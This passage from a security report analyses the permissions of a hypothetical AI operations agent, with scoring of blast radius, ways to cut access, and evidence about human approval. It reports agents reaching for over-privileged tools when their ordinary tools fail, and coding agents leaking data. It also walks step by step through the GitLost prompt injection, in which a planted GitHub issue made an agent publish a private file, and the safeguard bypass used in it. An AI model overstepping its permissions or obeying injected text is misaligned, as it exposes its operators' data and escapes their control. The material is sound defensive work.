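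In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and varied the conditions. Their results show how much an agent's use can change while its permissions stay the same:

- **Errors.** When every tool worked at once, Qwen3-8B used a broader tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With errors, it did so before trying all the ordinary tools in 56.6%.
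- **Model.** With errors, Kimi K2.5 used a broader tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5.2.
- **Instructions.** Telling Qwen3.5-397B to prefer the least privilege cut its early use of broader tools from 38.4% to 9.9%.

The percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents overreach, because the tools were simulated, the first call to every ordinary tool failed, and the models are older than current ones. The rates also depend on the test set-up. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the second, where, after an error, it often called tools that didn't exist. The comparisons within the second study are stronger evidence because the tasks and tools stayed the same.

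So 90 quiet days may be a poor guide to what `ops-agent` would do in an outage. It has read pod descriptions and log files while the company's systems worked normally. If those reads started failing, it might try to read the Vault secrets or create a deployment, neither of which it has done before. A new model might try these sooner.

### Trimming permissions to recorded use

AWS's unused-access analysis reports roles, keys, passwords and permissions with no recorded use in a given period. In IAM Access Analyzer, the customer chooses a period of 1 to 365 days, and the analysis skips permissions newer than that (AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*). In AWS Security Hub, the period is always 90 days, and AWS rechecks its findings every 24 hours (AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*). To help remove unused permissions, AWS can also suggest a narrower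 policy, which it says keeps the old policy's resource limits and conditions.

Policy generation instead drafts a new policy from up to 90 days of CloudTrail events. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* lists several limits. The feature doesn't identify individual data events, so for `ops-agent-role` the reviewer would have to add the get permission on `app-logs` by hand. It also omits passing a role, because CloudTrail doesn't track that action. The analysis includes refused requests, so the reviewer should check that the draft doesn't allow something AWS had denied.

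Neither feature would find any of the four unused pairs in `ops-agent`'s direct access, because all four are in Kubernetes, GitHub and Vault. The reviewer has to find them by comparing the calculated access with the logs.

The argument for removing unused permissions is that they give a hijacked or mistaken agent more ways to do damage and contribute nothing to its current work. In the example, removing the four unused permissions would cut the effective access of `ops-agent` from 13 pairs to 4, because none of the four pairs it uses leads to another identity. Removing a permission the agent needs is also fairly easy to notice, since a request fails and someone can restore it, whereas an unnecessary permission may go unnoticed until somebody misuses it.

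However, the request may fail at a bad time. Suppose `ops-agent` has permission to create deployments so that it can replace a broken payments service. If nothing broke in the last 90 days, the logs show no use of the permission, so trimming would remove it and the agent couldn't replace the service the next time it broke. Keeping the permission would leave effective access at 6 pairs, because it also gives access to the secrets in `payments`.

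A longer period helps, but less than one might expect. If a need arises at random r times a year on average, the chance that it doesn't arise at all in a period of T days is:

```
P(no recorded use) = e^(−rT/365)
```

If a task occurs at random, once a year on average, a 90-day period has a 78% chance of missing it, and a full year has a 37% chance. Longer periods also retain permissions for tasks the agent no longer does. Tasks on a fixed schedule are easier to handle. If the company renews a certificate every January, the reviewer can choose a period that includes January.

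Trimming permissions can break even ordinary software. Yeboah-Duako and Datta deployed reduced policies for several of their applications and ran the functions with the same inputs as before. One function stopped working because their analysis had missed a request made through another company's code. They note that methods based on logs instead miss any part of a program that didn't run during the logged period.

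Recorded use can also include actions the agent didn't need. If `ops-agent` had reacted to an error by reading every Vault secret it could, a policy based on its logs would still let it read them all. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the agent needed each action, even if it appears in the logs.

A company can make the logs more useful by holding recovery exercises during the period. If `ops-agent` has to replace a deliberately broken service in a test namespace, the audit log will show which permissions the repair requires, and the reviewer can keep the matching ones in `payments`.

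## Assessing the blast radius and choosing what to cut

The upper bound for `ops-agent` contains 13 operation-resource pairs, but they could cause very different amounts of harm. Listing pods does little damage by itself, while deleting customer exports could destroy data the company can't replace. The blast radius is the harm that could follow if the agent or an attacker misused the agent's effective access. To assess it, the reviewer needs facts that don't appear in any policy, such as what a bucket holds and whether the company has a copy.

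Some papers use "blast radius" more narrowly. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI agents' permissions, describes work that counts only the resources an identity can reach, which is close to effective access. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the term for the amount exposed, such as the number of records, and rates severity separately. A tool that follows either definition could report a large blast radius for an agent that can only read thousands of harmless files.

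### Four questions about each resource

It helps to group the pairs by resource, because the people who can judge the harm usually look after a database or a service, not a permission. The 13 pairs for `ops-agent` concern 10 resources. For each one, the reviewer asks its owner four questions:

| Question | Example with a low rating | Example with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is it? | Pod descriptions | Customer exports |
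| Can the company undo the action? | Creating a deployment, which an administrator can delete | Deleting files that have no backup |
| How much depends on it? | Old files in `app-logs` | `billing-job` |
| How far could damage spread before someone noticed? | Changing `billing-job`, which has no effect until the nightly run | Copying the payments database |

An action can be high-risk in one respect and low-risk in another. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for rating agents' actions, gives the example of restarting a load balancer, which shares traffic between servers. Many systems depend on the load balancer, but a brief restart barely affects it. Permanently deleting cache files, by contrast, can't be undone, but the files aren't sensitive.

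A resource's name is a poor guide to how much depends on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistaking a shared resource for a test one as one cause of dangerous actions by its coding agent. A reviewer who relies on the name can make the same mistake.

An action can also be irreversible even if the company still has all its data, because the company can't take back customer records that an outsider has copied. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Deleting the screenshots from GitHub wouldn't remove copies that other people had already made.

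Whether the company can undo an action depends partly on how soon somebody notices it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* treats the chance of recovery as the chance of detecting the damage multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. Suppose a company keeps backups for seven days. If it has a 50% chance of noticing a deletion within that week and a 90% chance of then restoring the files, its chance of recovery is 45%.

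### What a simple score shows and hides

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights that need only the type of operation: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or who may do what. `ops-agent` has no administrative pairs, so its scores are:

| Set | Read pairs | Write pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 6 | 2 | 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 12 |
| Effective access | 9 | 4 | 9 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 21 |

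Creating a deployment, changing the code of `billing-job` and deleting customer exports all count as writing. Nearly half of the effective access score comes from the five pairs that nobody granted to the agent.

The score is quick to calculate, and it shows that the agent's links to other identities add a lot of power. But creating a deployment and deleting customer exports both have a weight of 3, and reading those exports has a weight of 1, the same as listing pods. Parkinson and colleagues say their figure is not an "estimate of loss". They chose the weights to steer agents towards less powerful tools, and they left out confidentiality because another part of their proposal covers it.

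The reviewer can get a more useful ranking by also rating sensitivity and recoverability from 1 to 3. For sensitivity, 1 means routine internal information, 2 means confidential information or part of a live service, and 3 means customer data or credentials. For recoverability, 1 means the company can easily undo the action, 2 means repair takes a lot of work, and 3 means nobody can undo it. In the example, the company has no backup of `customer-exports` and can't recreate the older files.

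| Pair | Power | Sensitivity | Recoverability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete objects in `customer-exports` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Update the code of `billing-job` | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Get objects in `customer-exports` | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Read the payments database | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Create deployments in `payments` | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The other eight pairs score 3 or 6. Deleting the exports now ranks first, well above creating a deployment. Each rating covers only what the operation does directly. Updating `billing-job` also gives the agent access to the exports, but the pairs involving the exports have their own rows.

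These products are meant for sorting the list and should not be added together. Listing pods scores 3, so adding the scores would make listing pods in nine namespaces equal to deleting the exports. The ranking can also misplace a single pair. Permanently deleting a worthless cache file would score 3 × 1 × 3 = 9, the same as reading the payments database, so someone who knows the resources should check the order.

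Another method might rank the same resources differently. *Bounded Agents* (2026) scores each resource from 0 to 1 with a weighted average:

```
Score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity
```

Scope is the share of people and systems affected. Sending an external email scores 0.78, because nobody can recall it and it may reach many people. A user's calendar entry scores 0.14. The paper's security proof works for any consistent set of scores, so it isn't evidence that these weights are right. The method also gives each resource one score, so reading a bucket scores the same as deleting its contents.

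### Worst case and expected harm

The worst case is the most harm that the agent's access permits. Expected harm also takes into account how likely the harm is. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* estimates it by multiplying three factors:

```
Expected harm ≈ P(harmful action) × severity × blast radius
P(harmful action) = 1 − (1 − h)^T
```

Here h is the chance of a harmful action at each step, and T is the number of steps the agent takes before someone reviews its work. If h is 0.1%, an agent has a 9.5% chance of doing something harmful in 100 steps and an 18.1% chance in 200. By the paper's formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability when h is small, although the paper says it more than doubles.

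Ranking risks by expected harm can give a different order from ranking them by worst case. Suppose losing the customer exports would cost $2 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, so the expected annual harm is $2,000. Suppose also that faulty deployments cost $500 each and happen 20 times a year, for an expected annual harm of $10,000. The deployments then rank first by expected harm, even though losing the exports is the worst case.

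Expected harm is useful for dividing a limited budget between security measures, or for deciding whether an agent's benefits justify its risks. It works best for frequent, small losses, because the company has records of them. For the deletion, the 0.1% probability is little more than a guess. If the true figure were 1%, the expected harm would be $20,000 and the priorities would reverse.

The worst case is a better basis for deciding whether the agent should have a permission at all, and whether the company needs a backup. Like the upper bound, it doesn't require predicting what the model will do. But almost any useful agent can do serious damage, so a company that looked only at the worst case might never deploy one.

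A figure between the two is also possible. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) prices each action at a high estimate of the loss that would remain after recovery, instead of the average. In a simulation of purchasing agents, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so the expected loss on a $15,000 order is $3,750. The proposed system charges $7,800, because the loss stays below that amount in 95% of cases.

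The simulation also shows why a company with many agents can't assess each one separately. In it, 50 agents each have a limit of $50,000 per order, and the company can tolerate a total loss of $250,000. When a price alert prompts all the agents to buy at once, every order is within its limit, but the total loss averages 2.4 times what the company can tolerate. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, the loss reaches 48 times that amount. One malicious instruction that many agents read could have a similar effect.

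### Harm from combinations

Rating pairs one at a time can miss harm that comes from using several together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- The agent can process untrustworthy input.
- The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without approval from a person or another reliable check. The reasoning is that a prompt injection attack needs a way to reach the agent, something worth taking or damaging, and a way to do the damage. Removing any one of these stops the attack, even if the model follows the malicious instruction.

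A demonstration called GitLost had all three. It used GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in which an AI agent reads requests and carries out tasks in an organisation's repositories. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how the security firm Noma Labs carried out the attack in its tests, which it published in July 2026:

1. The researchers opened an issue, which is a public request or bug report, in a public repository. They wrote it to look like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting.
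2. An automated rule assigned the issue to someone, which started the workflow. The agent read the issue's title and text.
3. The agent followed the instructions in the issue and fetched the README file from the public repository and from a private one in the same organisation. The workflow had permission to read both.
4. The agent posted the contents as a comment on the public issue, where anyone could read them.

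An attacker would have needed no account in the organisation, no stolen credential and no programming skill. GitHub had safeguards against this kind of leak, but the researchers got past them by adding the word "Additionally" to the request.

The loop for calculating effective access would have added nothing here, because the agent never obtained another identity. Reading the issue, reading the private file and posting a comment score only 5 under the simple weights. These permissions look ordinary unless the reviewer considers that strangers can write the agent's input and read its output.

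Levi calls GitLost a vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the agent as misconfigured. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers don't think a code change can fix the problem. Whoever is to blame, a company can stop this leak by not giving workflows that read public issues access to private repositories. GitGuardian (2026) relays Noma's similar advice to give agents the narrowest permissions that work and never treat users' text as trusted instructions.

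`ops-agent` has all three properties through its direct access alone. It reads log files, which may include text from an attacker. It can read secrets in Vault, and it can change `infra` and create deployments. Under Meta's rule, it shouldn't run without supervision.

The 13 pairs cover only operations in the four systems, so they don't fully show whether the agent can communicate externally. If its pod can send requests to any website, the agent can send out whatever it reads. The reviewer has to check the pod's network access separately.

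Splitting the work between sessions may help, but only if the sessions stay separate. An agent still has the information it read earlier, so the version of the rule that Parkinson and colleagues propose counts every property the agent has had since the session began. If one session reads the logs and passes its notes to another that can change live systems, a malicious instruction in the logs can reach the second session through the notes.

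Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it. The rule doesn't protect against excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes, so an agent that reads only trusted input can still delete the wrong database.

### Comparing cuts by recomputing

To compare possible cuts, the reviewer makes each change in a copy of the data and runs the loop again:

| Change | Identities | Pairs | Simple score | Can `ops-agent` still delete customer exports? |
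|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 13 | 21 | Yes |
| Limit `deploy-role` to a protected branch | 6 | 10 | 14 | No |
| Remove permission to create deployments | 7 | 11 | 17 | Yes |
| Remove delete from `billing-role` | 8 | 12 | 18 | No |
| Remove write access to `infra` | 6 | 9 | 11 | No |

**To limit `deploy-role`**, the company protects the `main` branch of `infra` so that `ops-agent` can't push to it, then changes the role's trust policy to accept only workflows that run on `main`. Both steps are needed because the agent can currently push to `main`, and the role also accepts workflows on other branches, including any that someone adds later.

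This change removes `deploy-role` and `billing-role` from the agent's reach, so the agent can no longer change `billing-job` or read or delete the exports. The most serious pair left in the ranking is reading the payments database, with a product of 9. But a person now has to approve every change the agent proposes to `main`. If that person approves a malicious script without reading it, the old route works again, so the reviewer should record this dependence on a human decision.

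**Removing permission to create deployments** also removes the route through `payments-api` to the secrets in `payments`. However, the agent can still delete the exports through GitHub, and it can no longer replace a broken payments service.

**Removing the delete permission from `billing-role`** leaves a higher score than removing the permission to create deployments, but it prevents the most harmful action. The agent could still read the exports and change how the company bills its customers. The billing team would have to confirm that the nightly job doesn't need to delete old files.

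Removing write access to `infra` gives the lowest score in the table, but then the agent can't propose repairs to the company's configuration. Limiting `deploy-role` prevents the same deletion and lets the agent keep writing to other branches, so it is probably the better choice despite its higher score.

Both limiting `deploy-role` and removing permission to create deployments would leave 5 identities, 8 pairs and a score of 10. The reviewer should run the loop for each combination instead of adding up the separate reductions, because two routes can lead to the same resource. For example, removing `payments-api`'s permission to get secrets would leave the agent with 13 pairs and a score of 21, because the agent has a second route to those secrets.

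None of the changes in the table makes `ops-agent` comply with the Rule of Two. If the company removed both write access to `infra` and permission to create deployments, the remaining 7 pairs would all be reads, but the company would still have to block the pod's connections to outside addresses to comply.

### Ways to shrink the set

Tighter limits also restrict what an agent can do for the company. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the goal as the tightest containment that still lets the agent complete its task. Controls differ in where they apply and how much work they create.

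A permissions boundary on `billing-role` that allowed only get would prevent deletion, even if someone later broadened the role's own policy. But the company would have another policy to maintain, and the job would fail if it later needed other permissions and nobody updated the boundary. A resource policy that names the role's session can bypass the boundary.

If a program outside the agent attaches a session policy, the company can set a different limit for each task without creating a new role for each one. This would be a poor way to limit `deploy-role`, because the script that requests the role's credentials is in the repository the agent can change.

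**Narrow, short-lived tokens.** Restricting a token to one repository or to read access removes pairs. Shortening its life doesn't remove any if the agent keeps getting new tokens, as `ops-agent` does, but it limits what a thief can do with a copy. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. To use short-lived tokens, the company needs a reliable service to issue new ones, and the agent stops working if that service fails.

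**Admission rules on content.** Kubernetes permissions can't allow an agent to create only certain kinds of deployment, but an admission rule can. Narasimha gives a policy that lets agents change workloads but not delete them or reduce them to zero running copies. The API server enforces the policy, so it still applies if the agent bypasses its usual tools and calls Kubernetes directly.

For `ops-agent`, a rule could require new deployments to use a service account with no permissions and to load no secrets. That would leave 7 identities, 12 pairs and a score of 20, and the agent could still create deployments. But if the payments service needs its secrets, the agent couldn't replace it.

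The company could instead allow `payments-api` only with the payments service's own container image and settings. The rule would have to check everything that affects what the container runs, including its start command and environment variables. It would also have to check the deployment itself, because a built-in Kubernetes controller creates the pods, and a rule that applied only to pods created under the agent's identity would never take effect.

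**Network limits.** Narasimha recommends blocking all outgoing connections from an agent's pod except those to a short list of addresses, such as the model provider's. This removes one of the 13 pairs only if it blocks a system that pair depends on, but it can remove the outward channel from Meta's combination. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, and the agent can't look up documentation on unlisted websites.

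These limits take continuing work. Anthropic says each new capability needs its own configuration in the sandbox that isolates its coding agent's tools.

### Measures that leave the set unchanged

Backups and delays reduce the harm from an action without removing the agent's permission. If the company kept copies of `customer-exports` that the agent couldn't reach, the recoverability rating for deletion would fall from 3 to 1 and the product from 27 to 9. After the PocketOS incident, Railway introduced a similar safeguard for its API, a 48-hour delay on deleting storage volumes. Neither measure helps if the agent leaks the data.

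Logs and alerts can help someone notice damage sooner. Rate limits slow the agent down, which helps if it is deleting thousands of files but not if one request can delete a whole volume.

Mohammadi's simulation included an emergency stop that halted all the agents once losses reached the company's limit. Losses still ended slightly above the limit when the system detected them immediately, and at 2.2 times the limit when detection was slow. A budget that reserved money before each order kept losses within the limit in all 300 runs, although it allowed only 14% of the orders in the sudden burst. Even with this budget, losses can still exceed the limit if the system underestimates what an order could cost.

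### How much human approval helps

Requiring human approval also leaves the permission in place, because the approver can say yes. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records.

Approval works only if people read the requests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people were careless.

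The August article describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

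The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their employer's systems. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

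The results suggest that a company should make few approval requests, each covering a larger piece of work. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference may be because plans are more often wrong or because people want to improve them, but it suggests that people look more closely at a whole plan. For `ops-agent`, one review of each change to `main` is likely to work better than a prompt before every command.

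Many companies may not require human review even for high-risk AI actions. JumpCloud, which sells identity management software, surveyed 800 IT leaders in the UK and US. *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an ITPro column by one of JumpCloud's co-founders, reports that a quarter of organisations required this review, down from 40% six months earlier.

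### Elastic least privilege

A fixed set of permissions has to cover every task the agent might do, so it is usually too broad for the task at hand. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which the agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others for a limited time.

The agent's owner sets a baseline of permissions the agent always has and an envelope of permissions it may request. The company's security team sets a ceiling, which forbids certain operations and combinations, including having all three of Meta's properties at once. A separate program issues each temporary permission, which under the suggested settings lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

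Borrowing a permission uses up a budget that refills over time. The program deducts more per minute for more powerful permissions, for repeated requests, and as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. It multiplies the deduction by 1.5 if the agent has one of the three properties and by 3 if it has two, and it refuses to grant the third. The agent can see these deductions and return a permission early to save its budget.

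Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coding agent. To fix a failing build, the agent first gets temporary permission to read the code, then permission to write for six minutes, which uses 93 units in total. Getting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In another task, a malicious instruction directs the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before access to a ninth requires too many units, but the ceiling blocks the permission it needs to publish anything.

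These figures come from a short simulation with invented settings, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well the scheme works. Agents might ignore the costs, or avoid them so strongly that they don't finish their tasks. A hijacked agent could also spend the whole budget and block legitimate work.

To find an upper bound, the reviewer should start from the envelope, not the baseline, because a hijacked agent can request anything in the envelope that the ceiling allows. The scheme limits how much access the agent can hold at once and for how long, but as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, a leak can take only seconds. The ceiling should therefore block permissions that could cause irreversible harm, or each use of them should require approval.

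### Whether narrower access means fewer incidents

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) found that 76% of companies whose AI systems had more access than they needed reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that gave their systems only the necessary access. A research firm interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone for the survey in December 2025.

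With about 200 answers, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the survey can't show that excess access caused the incidents. Respondents reported both at the same time, and a company that has had an incident may decide afterward that its AI system had too much access. Companies that use AI more heavily may also grant more access and have more incidents. Rates varied widely by industry, from 84% in financial services to 36% in media and entertainment.

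The survey also found that companies that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. This correlation probably doesn't mean that a company could halve its incidents by becoming less confident.

"Incident" is also loosely defined. Overall, 59% of companies reported one, including 24% that only suspected it. If the companies with excess access are the 70% that said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same job would get, the rates of 76% and 17% average out at about 58%, so they probably include suspected incidents too.

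Teleport, which sells software for controlling this kind of access, says in its press release headline that over-privileged AI systems "drive" higher incident rates (Teleport, 2026). The survey doesn't establish that causal claim. A company could test it by randomly assigning different permissions to similar agents, running them on the same tasks in a test environment, and comparing the damage. The case for limiting `deploy-role` doesn't depend on the result, because recomputing the agent's access already shows that the change removes the agent's route to the customer exports.
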